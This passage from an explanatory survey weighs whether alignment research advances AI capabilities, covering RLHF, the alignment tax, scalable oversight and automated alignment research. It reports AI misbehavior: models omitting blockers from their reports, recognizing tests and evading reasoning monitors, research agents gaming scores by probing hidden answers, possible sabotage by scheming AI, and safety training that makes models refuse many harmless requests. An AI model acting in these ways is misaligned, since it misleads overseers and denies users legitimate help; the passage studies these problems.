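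OpenAI reported mixed results for the next two models in the series in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the models were able to report the obstacles even when they didn't.

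Better alignment scores are also harder to trust if a model knows it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing this than its predecessor, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Recognizing tests and evading monitors both depend on capability, so the evidence about a more capable model's alignment can be less reliable even if its alignment has not changed.

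Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argued in November 2025 that good conduct by current models is weak evidence that later ones will behave well. He expected developers to be able to fix misbehavior they could easily detect, but he thought the reasons to expect alignment to be hard mostly did not yet apply.

One of those reasons is that people cannot reliably correct a model that understands the work much better than they do. Another is that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons, such as to avoid being retrained, and would then stop when those reasons no longer applied. Hubinger was most worried about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Gaining money and influence helps with almost any objective in such tasks, so the training could reward a model for seeking power in general.

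Hubinger's argument resembles Soares's but does not need a sudden jump. Alignment could remain good for years and then weaken as models became more capable than their supervisors and trained on longer tasks. Both arguments have the weakness that good results today are little evidence against them. But Hubinger's is easier to test as models develop, because researchers can train small models on long tasks that reward gaining influence and check whether the models also seek influence in other settings.

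GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were the kind Hubinger considers manageable, because OpenAI's tests caught them before release. If a more capable model had the same faults but hid them during testing, its high scores would look like evidence that alignment improves with capability.

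## Whether alignment work also makes models more capable

Alignment research may make models more capable, even if making them more capable does not align them. A researcher trying to make AI safer could therefore bring dangerous systems closer, which is why Soares objected to most projects that advance both alignment and capabilities. The main example is RLHF, which Anthropic counts as safety research and OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. People who worry about the same dangers disagree about whether developing it was a mistake.

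### How RLHF works

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a reward. It is unclear, for example, how to express "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a robot might score well on a rough approximation without doing what people want. They connected this difficulty to worries about misaligned AI. They also had a practical aim, writing that overcoming the difficulty would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning.

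In their method, a person watches two clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards it gives to the two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

*P* = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. That chance rises to 73% if the first clip leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. The agent is then trained by reinforcement learning to earn as much predicted reward as it can. People keep comparing new clips during training because the agent could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

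Alignment research made AI agents slightly more capable as early as 2017. That year, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. On some tasks, agents did better when trained on people's comparisons of their behavior than when trained on the task's real score. The researchers thought the comparisons might have guided learning better than the score did.

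OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
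3. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its parameters to raise the scores that the reward model gave them.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The researchers point out that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of these contractors and the researchers who instructed them, a much narrower target than human values.

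### InstructGPT and the GPT-4 exams

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

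Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. A company with no interest in safety could therefore have a commercial reason to do the same work.

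The first versions did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including two of reading comprehension, one of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, and one of French-to-English translation. To narrow the gap, the team mixed some of the original pretraining, which was predicting ordinary text, into the training with the reward model. Scores improved on every test, and the model beat GPT-3 at choosing endings but still did worse on the others. The contractors liked its answers about as much as before.

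Those tests covered only a small part of what people used the model for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model could therefore score lower on the tests and still become much more useful.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, sometimes by a lot.

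| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Psychology | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| **Average of all 28** | **73.7%** | **74.0%** |

Many of these swings are probably noise. The microeconomics section has only 30 questions, so its 13-point drop is a difference of four answers.

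### Adding ability and making it usable

The InstructGPT and GPT-4 results are consistent if RLHF mostly makes existing ability easier to use. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT told the story. Ouyang and colleagues say GPT-3 could also perform such tasks with more careful prompting.

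Prompting gives a rough way to separate new skill from existing skill that training brings out. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with well-chosen examples. On a log-odds scale, InstructGPT's lead fell from 1.73 to 0.90, so a good prompt made up about half the difference. The other half could be new skill, or existing skill that the prompt failed to bring out.

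The GPT-4 exams were a test of this kind. The prompts included worked examples in the same format, so even the model without RLHF could tell what to do, and RLHF made almost no difference to the average score. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers because it expected its method to favor the model that had learned to follow instructions.

If capability means what a system can do when someone directs it at a task, a method that makes the system easier to direct adds little capability. But the distinction between alignment and capability is less clear for agents. Suppose an agent has the skill for every step of a 100-step task but has a 1% chance of misreading its instructions at each step, and one misreading ruins the task. It will finish about 37% of its tasks. If better training cuts the chance of a misreading to 0.1%, it will finish about 90%. The agent has learned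 no new skill for any step, but it can now usually complete tasks that it used to fail more often than not.

Making models easier to direct also makes them more useful to people with bad aims. When asked to write toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers when trained with RLHF only to be helpful. Training them to be both helpful and harmless made them much less harmful while keeping them very helpful.

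### Whether RLHF did more good than harm

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano defended the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with help from AI, judge what a model does and train it on their judgments. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this would take too much human effort, so they had little interest in its deeper problems, such as actions whose consequences people cannot evaluate. A working version let researchers study those problems. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, also rely on learning a reward from expensive human judgments.

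Christiano thought safety work sped up AI progress only slightly, because only a few people do it and they are not trying to speed AI up. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer (0.3% of four years is about four days). He also argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and investment would have risen more abruptly once they realized what the models could do.

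The main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which they considered almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

They disagreed most about what would have happened without reinforcement learning. Christiano thought training on good example conversations instead would have had a very similar effect. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, its easy access, and the public's ignorance of how good language models already were. He thought people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. The critic thought it would have been much harder to produce enough good conversations, and that training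 on them would have given developers less control over what a chatbot said.

They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. The critic said Anthropic was the only capabilities-focused company that had built the necessary system, and that many of its staff came from OpenAI. In a reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. He thought Schulman, who specialized in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. The critic answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, so his work was not independent evidence.

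There is some evidence about the first disagreement. Christiano compared two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one fine-tuned on examples and the other trained with reinforcement learning, and thought the difference between them was modest. But other commenters noted that the examples were answers people had rated highly, which is a form of human feedback, and that the two models might have had different pretraining data. The critic cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, as a product that lacked RLHF and was not commercially viable, but the claim that it lacked RLHF relied on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

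The InstructGPT experiment is better evidence because its versions started from the same model. The contractors liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with a good prompt, then the model trained only on demonstrations, and the model trained with reinforcement learning best. So imitation alone would have provided some of the improvement in a chatbot, as Christiano argued, but reinforcement learning added more that customers could notice.

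The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the increase might bring AGI one or two weeks closer. The critic thought that, dollar for dollar, this money sped up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it went directly toward that goal. That would raise Christiano's estimate to 3 to 10 weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much more intense, which such averages capture poorly.

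Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or was harmful because it advanced capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would happen eventually, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits. This is a good answer, but it limits the benefits he can claim. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, his team gave alignment researchers one extra year to study its failures, and he has to weigh that year against however many weeks closer the work brought AGI.

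That comparison probably favors the early research, unless ChatGPT intensified the race far more than Christiano thought. It would not justify all later work with RLHF. Christiano wrote that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

### The alignment tax

Alignment training can also make a model less capable. Researchers call the loss an alignment tax, or a safety tax when the training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

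*T* = max(0, *J*before − *J*after)

where *J* is the model's average performance on reasoning tasks before and after the safety training. If performance improves, the tax is zero.

Anthropic found that the alignment tax could depend on a model's size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports testing models on programming problems with and without a prompt meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. In another comparison the tax was small and did not significantly depend on size.

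A few months later, Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern for RLHF. Small models did much worse on a wide range of tests after the training. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did better than before when given only a question, and about the same when also given examples, as one would expect if RLHF had taught them what the examples would otherwise have shown. RLHF on ordinary conversations even made models already fine-tuned on code better at programming. The researchers presumed that these models had become better at following instructions in general.

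Bai and colleagues warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. But large models can also become less capable if the alignment training is clumsy or goes too far. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that models lost more capability as RLHF pushed the reward higher. The best compromise between reward and capability came from averaging each parameter's values from before and after the training.

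The tax became a larger concern with reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. They trained it on 1,000 refusals, each with the same kind of brief reasoning. The rate of harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. It had scored 40.8% before it learned to reason at length, so the safety training more than cancelled the gain from reasoning.

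With refusals that included long reasoning, the score fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions. Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, but in one of their own tests, a different model lost only one percentage point on the science test. That model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the long refusals came from a model of the same family. They guessed that familiar text does less damage. However, this model's safety also improved less.

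Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this guess by having a model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the original brief refusals lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten version lowered it only to 48.7%. The rewritten version led to a slightly lower safety score (96.3% compared with 99.5%). On another set of examples, rewriting helped much less, raising the reasoning score after training from 40.7% to 44.1%.

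Sun and colleagues tried to prevent the loss while the model was training. At each step, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change the parameters. Their method calculates one gradient for safety, *g*s, and another for reasoning, *g*r. If the two conflict, so that their product *g*s · *g*r is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

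*g*new = *g*s − ((*g*s · *g*r) / |*g*r|²) × *g*r

In a model with two parameters, the reasoning gradient might be (1, 0) and the safety gradient (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1. The formula changes the safety gradient to (0, 2), dropping the part that would harm reasoning and keeping the part that does not affect it. This protection is approximate because each step has a finite size and the gradients change along the way.

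In their November 2026 tests, the method nearly eliminated the loss.

| Model | Safety training | Reasoning or general score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues | Brief refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| 32 billion, same study | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| 7 billion, Xie and colleagues | Brief refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% |
| 7 billion, same study | The same refusals in the model's own words | 57.8% | 48.7% |
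| 14 billion, Sun and colleagues | The worst of five rival methods | 73.4% | 64.4% |
| 14 billion, same study | Their own method | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The studies used different tests, so only rows from the same study are comparable. On the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the new method lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 86.6% to 85.3% while greatly improving the safety of the model's reasoning.

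Safety training can also have drawbacks that a reasoning score does not measure. The model that Sun and colleagues tested for excessive caution originally refused about 5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, but refused 48% after safety training. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22%. The resulting model kept its skill at mathematics but was still much more likely than the original to refuse legitimate users.

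Other recent methods also avoid most of the loss in capability. According to *Beyond SFT* (2025), training on example answers harmed reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved both reasoning and safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding alignment data during pretraining only marginally affected general capabilities. In *ReSI* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues automated the search for better safety training and accepted a new version of a model only if it still followed instructions well and did not refuse too many harmless requests. They say the method largely preserved general capabilities.

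The alignment tax therefore comes from particular methods, and researchers can often reduce it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is inevitable. But most of the recent experiments measure refusal of harmful requests, which is a small part of alignment. They give little indication of how much capability an agent would lose if it were made to stay restrained during days of unsupervised work.

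A low alignment tax has a drawback for anyone trying to slow capabilities down. Ouyang and colleagues argued that companies may not adopt a safety method that makes their models worse, so alignment researchers should look for methods that do little harm to performance. A method that makes models more useful will spread even faster, because companies will want it for their products. Critics of RLHF object to the same features that get an alignment method adopted.

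### Interpretability

Interpretability research could advance capabilities because an engineer who understands why a design works might be able to improve it. A clear example involves induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. Anthropic's interpretability researchers described them in 2022. Later that year, a Stanford-led team used a small test based on this behavior to identify an ability that some alternatives to the standard language-model architecture lacked, then designed a new architecture, H3, to supply it.

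In this documented case, an interpretability finding contributed to an architecture. How much the finding mattered is harder to judge, because an older memory test that the team also used exposed a similar weakness, and the team might have found the same design without the work on induction heads. One example also does not show that interpretability has sped up progress in the leading models.

Interpretability research can affect a model's safety without making the model more capable. *EvalSafetyGap* describes studies that located components associated with refusal in particular models. Developers could use such findings to make refusals more reliable, but someone with access to a model's parameters could also try to disable those components. If that worked, the model's existing knowledge would become available to people its developers wanted it to refuse.

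Ngo and Critch expect larger gains from interpretability, such as more skilled behavior from existing models and faster development of new ones. These gains are still mostly predictions. The predictions are reasonable because engineers usually benefit from understanding what they build, but reinforcement learning and larger training runs have produced enormous gains without much of this understanding, so the lack of it may not be the main limit on capabilities research.

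### Scalable oversight

The argument that scalable oversight will advance capabilities is more direct, because a method that helps people recognize better answers can also be used to train models to produce them. Suppose reviewers pick the better of two difficult proofs only 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, about 40 of them must vote for the majority to be right 90% of the time. With an AI assistant that raised a reviewer's accuracy to 90%, one reviewer could provide equally reliable training data.

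In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano predicted that better feedback, from people and AI working together, would keep making AI systems more useful, and that people would object to it for the same reasons they objected to RLHF. One of the projects he was most excited about was training AI to give more correct answers to questions where people cannot easily judge the answers. A model that did this would be more capable by almost anyone's definition.

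There is less evidence that research on scalable oversight has already made models more capable. In a small 2018 experiment, debate, a method proposed for supervising AI, made image classification more accurate. AI judges are now common in training. Sun and colleagues used one language model to write guidelines for each prompt and another to score the answers, and they used AI graders to train general reasoning as well as safety. This shows that the same kind of tool can serve both purposes, but it doesn't show that the graders came from research on scalable oversight. Companies also have their own reasons to build good graders.

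Researchers could measure how much an oversight method adds to a model's capabilities by training two copies of the model on the same difficult problems, one with an ordinary grader and the other with a grader improved by the method, and then comparing their skill on new problems. They would also need to check whether the second copy was more honest about its mistakes. If it became more skilled but no more honest, the method would have contributed mainly to capabilities.

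## Whether alignment can keep pace once AI does the research

People have done most of the research in both fields so far, but AI systems are doing a growing share of it. If they speed up one field before the other, that field could pull far ahead quickly. Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 but does the same for alignment research only in 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would advance as far as it used to in 20 years, and alignment research as far as it used to in two. If alignment research sped up first, it would gain the 18 extra years of progress instead.

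There is little data on which order is more likely. Chan, Padarath and colleagues write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, and that it is unclear whether safety teams gain as much from AI tools as other teams do. Automation could give researchers more time to supervise AI, but they might spend that time on capabilities instead.

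### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public track how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

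A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its model development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

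The estimate relies on Claude's judgment of its own work. It can also jump when a new model moves many tasks over a threshold at once. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, so the share it leads could rise quickly again.

How much AI speeds up research depends on more than the share of the work it leads. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

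Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next, which is a large part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

More computing power explains some of the recent acceleration. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's speedup in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. The argument uses a model in which

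progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *K* is the compute available for experiments. Ten times the labor with the same compute gives only about 3.5 times the progress. In a field that depended less on compute, with an exponent of 0.9 on labor, the same increase would give 7.9 times the progress. This is a reason to hope that AI labor will help alignment more, since much alignment research needs relatively little compute.

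### A forecast of which field speeds up first

In January 2026, one forecaster weighed this advantage against several disadvantages and predicted that most areas of capabilities research would become ten times faster before safety research did. The five safety areas in the forecast were interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities. The five capabilities areas were pretraining algorithms, later training, training data, the software that turns models into agents, and the efficiency of training and running models.

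The forecaster rated every area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers meaning that AI could speed up the area more easily. The ratings combined the forecaster's judgment with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving more weight to the forecaster's. Averaging the areas on each side gives these results.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on what works | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
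| Limited by labor more than by compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Low risk of sabotage by misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Plenty of existing papers and code | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

Agent software (7.35) and efficiency (7.09) scored highest, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. An engineer who makes training cheaper can measure the savings, but a theorist has no comparable number to show that a theory of alignment is right. Pretraining algorithms were the exception among the capabilities areas, scoring below three of the safety areas because testing them takes so much compute.

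The conclusion depends almost entirely on feedback. Without it, the averages would be 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities. The weight on compute matters too, but it would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for the two sides to be equal. The forecaster was quite unsure of the weights and had spent only about a week on the question.

The scores also predict only the order in which AI will speed up research areas. A lead of 1.24 points could mean that alignment lags by a month or by ten years, and the length of the lag matters far more than the order. A sufficiently capable AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time. The forecast leaves out how much of the work can be done in parallel, which matters a great deal if Soares is right that alignment needs long chains of steps done in sequence.

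Even so, the reasoning about feedback is convincing. As a remedy, the forecaster advised safety researchers to turn more of their problems into ones where they can measure progress with a number. Anthropic did this in two sets of experiments in 2026.

### Supervising a stronger model

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in scalable oversight. The problem is how a capable AI can learn from a weaker supervisor without copying the supervisor's mistakes. A language model with half a billion parameters stood in for human supervisors, and one with 4 billion stood in for the more capable AI.

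The task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The weak model labeled the training examples, with some errors, and the strong model learned from those labels. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's score, *S* is the strong model's score after learning from the weak model, and *C* is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. Suppose *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%. A method that gives an *S* of 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that gives an *S* of 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

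In the actual experiment, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, which could build on the human versions, reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran their own experiments, and shared findings on a forum. One simple method, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the strong model first on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments.

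Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the agents did much better when each started from a different, vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Making them follow a fixed workflow also hurt their results.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and used it instead of the weak model's labels. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but the agents kept finding new tricks as the researchers blocked the old ones.

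### Fixing ten alignment failures

A larger experiment came closer to the everyday work of aligning a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open model. The agents had up to 48 hours, and each method could train the model for about half an hour on one processor. They could not copy the behavior of a stronger model.

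Each method was measured on a benchmark by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. Raising a model's score from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing half the gap on one and an eighth on the other would give √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25. The mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one.

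For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. It reduced the fault in almost all audits with Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of work on technical AI safety and had each published on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting new agents from the human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

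Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a fair contest. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of the agents' lead is luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, but being able to make 150 attempts is also a real advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training processors, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

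The methods may also have reduced the models' capabilities by an amount the experiment was too small to detect. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly lowered scores on tests of knowledge, math or following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With only 200 test prompts, the check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but ten in the same direction suggest a real alignment tax.

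Chen and colleagues found less cheating in their study, though they may have missed some. They confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score by chance. They did not report any of the 39 as a success. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

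### What carried over

The best weak-to-strong method had a PGR of 0.94 on new math tasks and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. The next best reached 0.75 on math but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial-scale model, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect a better version might work, but also think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

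The fixes for the ten faults carried over better. They still worked on open models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, though the originals had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. In separate week-long runs, the agents also reduced all ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

In the most realistic test, a weaker model tried to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some alignment training but not most of it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit. The released Claude Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

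This is the best evidence so far that AI could help align its successors. But the agent chose its data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and Anthropic's audits had missed the recklessness behind the 2026 intrusions. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, where Pachocki and Hubinger expect good behavior to come under the most pressure.

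### Alignment research without a score

Both experiments used problems that were unusually well suited to automation. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single, objective measure of success. It also says that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems. For example, no benchmark can safely test whether a model would refuse a real chance to seize power.

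Some alignment problems can be measured, but only slowly. If a method takes half an hour to test, one agent can test up to 48 a day. But if a failure appears only after three days of unsupervised work, each trial takes three days, and detecting rare failures takes many trials. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that even if alignment never stops improving, it will improve more slowly than capability.

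Without a reliable score, someone has to judge whether the research is right, and the researcher might be an AI whose alignment is in doubt. Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research describes two ways to do this, which are evaluating the research itself and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who knows little physics relies on the process when they trust a string theory textbook because respected professors wrote it. Researchers usually have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They have much less evidence of this for an AI, so they need to check its output more thoroughly.

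How well people can judge the work depends on the kind of research. Some projects aim to raise a metric, as both of Anthropic's experiments did. Others are ordinary empirical science, which people have long known how to evaluate through experiments. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge because people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and alignment researchers already disagree about which of their colleagues' work is good.

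Carlsmith separates poor research from deliberate sabotage. An AI with no hidden aims might still produce bad research through sycophancy or reward hacking. The biased reasoning behind the 2026 intrusions would also be a serious fault in a researcher. An AI secretly seeking power could do more harm by hiding flaws in its work or pretending to be less capable than it was.

The amount of work makes all of this harder to catch. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. What the reviewers catch therefore depends heavily on how well the automated system ranks the records.

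Carlsmith still thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He would start with empirical work that people can check, using large numbers of automated researchers to improve the checks, including ways to detect scheming. People could then use the better checks on conceptual research. Anthropic similarly hopes its weak-to-strong methods might help train AI to judge fuzzier work.

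This order is sensible because it does not require anyone to trust the AI fully at the start. Its weakness, as usual with scalable oversight, is that researchers can test the checks only on questions with known answers. It also takes time. Carlsmith points out that the difficulty of evaluating research will slow the automation of capabilities research too, but this helps little if capabilities research depends more on work with a clear score.

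### How companies divide their effort

A company could also give alignment more of its resources, but outsiders know little about the current split. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives one of the few figures, reporting that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20.

The figure covers one week at one company, which decided what counted as safety, a broader category than alignment. The figure probably understates the effort spent on safety, since Anthropic says safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. A team of 20 people studying a small model's internals might use less compute in a month than one large training run uses in an hour.

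Counting staff or papers would avoid that problem but create others. One engineer may work on both alignment and capabilities in the same week, and a paper on RLHF could count as either. Ngo's objection to counting applications researchers as capabilities researchers also applies. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking headcount, the distribution of compute and staff surveys together, because each measure has different flaws.

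Compute will become a better measure as AI does more of the research, because companies will then use it for labor as well as experiments. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues report, the cost of one researcher's eight-hour day would buy 300 hours of an agent's time. A company that gave its alignment agents only a small share of its compute would limit how many agents it could run as well as their experiments.

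### Proposals to slow capabilities research

More resources may not be enough if capabilities research accelerates sharply, so some people want to slow it down. In an interview in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, said that leading companies should avoid using their vast computing power to improve their models.

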